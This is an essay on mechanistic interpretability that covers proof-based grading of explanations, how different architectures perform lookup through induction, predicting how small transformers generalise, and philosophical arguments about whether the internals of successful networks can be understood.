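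The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 9, 12 and 10, it gives about 90% of its attention to 12. Because attention takes a weighted average, if the network picks 12 from every input that ends in 10 and otherwise contains only 12s, 10s and 5s, and does the same with 9s in place of 5s, it must also pick 12 when both 5 and 9 are present. A proof can therefore skip all inputs with four different numbers. Even shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for how they combine.

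| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Examine parts separately, using the fact that some barely vary with one of the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Examine parts separately, without using that fact | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs thus guarantee less. But the last two proofs are about equally long, and the one that uses more knowledge of the mechanism guarantees twice as much. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of a given length tended to guarantee more for networks that fitted the simplified description better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

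In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed how useful such a grade can be. They trained 100 networks to work out the combined effect of two successive rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on their explanation ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Proofs based on an earlier team's explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, although that team's interventions had found no evidence against it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the earlier explanation couldn't be right, they got similar results. Their own proofs guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and many of these turned out to work differently from their explanation. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful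 one, though, because researchers may have turned a good explanation into a poor proof.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small errors accumulate. Each simplification introduces an error, and a proof has to cover the case where these errors add up in the worst possible way. In Gross and colleagues' networks, simplifying three tables of weights separately led to a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Yip and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They found that a layer in their networks approximates an integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The real error was 3–5%, but they could prove only that it was below 48–70%.

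People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. So far, this gives useful guarantees for single layers but not for a whole language model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without guarantees, by approximating the distribution of activations layer by layer. With 256 units per layer, this beat running the network on random inputs, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, the networks had random weights, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work on large trained ones.

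A proof of accuracy can also help justify relying on a network, because it covers every possible input, not only those in a test set. However, it requires an exact definition of the inputs and the right answers. Such a definition is easy to write when the inputs are four numbers between 0 and 63, but nobody has one for chest X-rays.

### How architectures look things up

In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the next item should be 3, because 3 followed C before. Transformers can make this prediction in two steps, using a method called induction. One attention layer copies information about the first C to the position of the 3. When C appears again, an attention head in a later layer uses that information to find the 3 and copy it. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others argued that these "induction heads" may account for much of language models' ability to learn from their prompts. Their evidence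 was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, 2025) used this mechanism to investigate why state-space models and other alternatives to Transformers tend to be worse at recall. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures on sequences with 32 pairs. Then they replaced the first C with another letter, so that the model could no longer give the right answer. Next, they restored the original activations at one position between the layers. If restoring them at the 3 brought back the answer, the model must have stored the link between C and 3 there, as induction requires.

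Transformers passed this test almost perfectly, and so did Based, which combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute. Mamba, a state-space model, gave the right answer a probability of up to 90%. But restoring its activations helped only at the final C, so its first layer had usually already done the whole lookup. The H3 architecture barely learned the task.

Mamba's layers also contain a short convolution, a filter that covers four neighbouring tokens. The model failed when Arora and colleagues retrained it without the filter or with a one-token filter. It improved abruptly when the filter covered two tokens, which is just enough to link a number to the letter before it. Interventions inside Mamba confirmed that the filter moves information about the letter. A short filter may not be enough, though, because the Hyena architecture also has one and reached only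 30%.

This is close to an answer to Buckner's question about why one architecture succeeds where another fails, and it comes from studying internals. But studying a trained Mamba could only suggest that the filter mattered, so Arora and colleagues had to train other models without it to confirm this. The architecture didn't completely determine the mechanism. On a second recall task, in which the linked items don't have to be next to each other, Mamba without the filter learned two-step induction, much as a transformer does.

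### Predicting behaviour on new data

Two accounts of a network can fit all the familiar data and still predict different failures on unfamiliar data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should be able to use interpretations to anticipate such failures.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. Under one, a string is correct if it has equally many opening and closing brackets, and under the other, it is correct if the brackets are properly nested. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(((" satisfies neither. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string.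 On the new kind, some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first bracket.

Some networks had attention heads that distinguished the places in familiar strings where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues could therefore use a network's internals on familiar data to predict how it would treat unfamiliar data.

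They then made every head spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of head became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected if that head helped carry it out, but networks with the more common type became better at it. The presence of the more common type therefore predicts that a network will follow the rule, even though the head works against it, just as the presence of firefighters is a sign of the fire they are fighting. A network's internals can thus help answer a question about generalisation without showing what causes its outputs.

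This method would be hard to use in the hospital. To know how far to trust the prediction, the hospital would have to train many similar networks and test them on scans where the technician's letter and the fluid don't go together. If it had those scans, it could test its own network on them directly.

### Can we infer meaning from success?

All these researchers had to examine their networks closely. Someone might hope for a general argument instead:

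1. A network can generalise on a hard task only by exploiting structure in the world.
2. To exploit that structure, it has to represent it.
3. People can understand what such a network represents and how it uses it.
4. So the internals of any network that succeeds on a hard task are understandable.

In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack defends something like the first two premises. He argues that a system can't behave intelligently without representations that reflect the structure of the world, because no training set could cover every possible input and a learner with no constraints would fail.

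This is a good argument for the first premise, as long as "structure in the world" includes facts like which hospital took a scan. It supports the second less strongly, because the constraint may lie in the architecture. For example, the shared filters of a convolutional network suit pictures in which objects can appear anywhere. But no unit has to carry information about this fact, so by Harding's conditions the network needn't represent it.

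The third premise is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if the conjecture is false. That gives researchers a reason to want it to be true, but it isn't evidence for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that networks generalise by picking up regularities, and that anything with regularities can be described more briefly. But a brief description may still be hard to understand, and they point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

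The modular addition network supports the conjecture, but people already understood the task, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks for rearrangements of five objects. Ilyas and colleagues found patterns in photographs that help networks but that people can't see, which is evidence against the conjecture as a claim about all successful networks.

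In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Engineers can define and train an image classifier in fewer than a hundred lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording therefore thought we should look for understanding in the learning set-up, such as the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, rather than in the trained weights. If they are right, we might one day explain why networks succeed without ever learning what the representations in most of them mean.

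Simon and colleagues also concentrate on training. In their view, training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because information is missing. Engineers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues still see value in studying trained networks. They compare their theory of learning to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

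The studies of small networks support this division of labour. Nanda and colleagues needed both weight decay, which is part of the set-up, and the five frequencies they found in the trained weights to explain the jump in accuracy. The rule a bracket network learned could depend on the random seed, even with the same architecture and training data. One could call the seed part of the set-up too, but nobody knows how to work out its effect without training the network and examining or testing the result. Lillicrap and Kording's advice is therefore more useful for explaining why a kind of network tends to succeed than for telling a hospital what its own network will do with an unusual scan.
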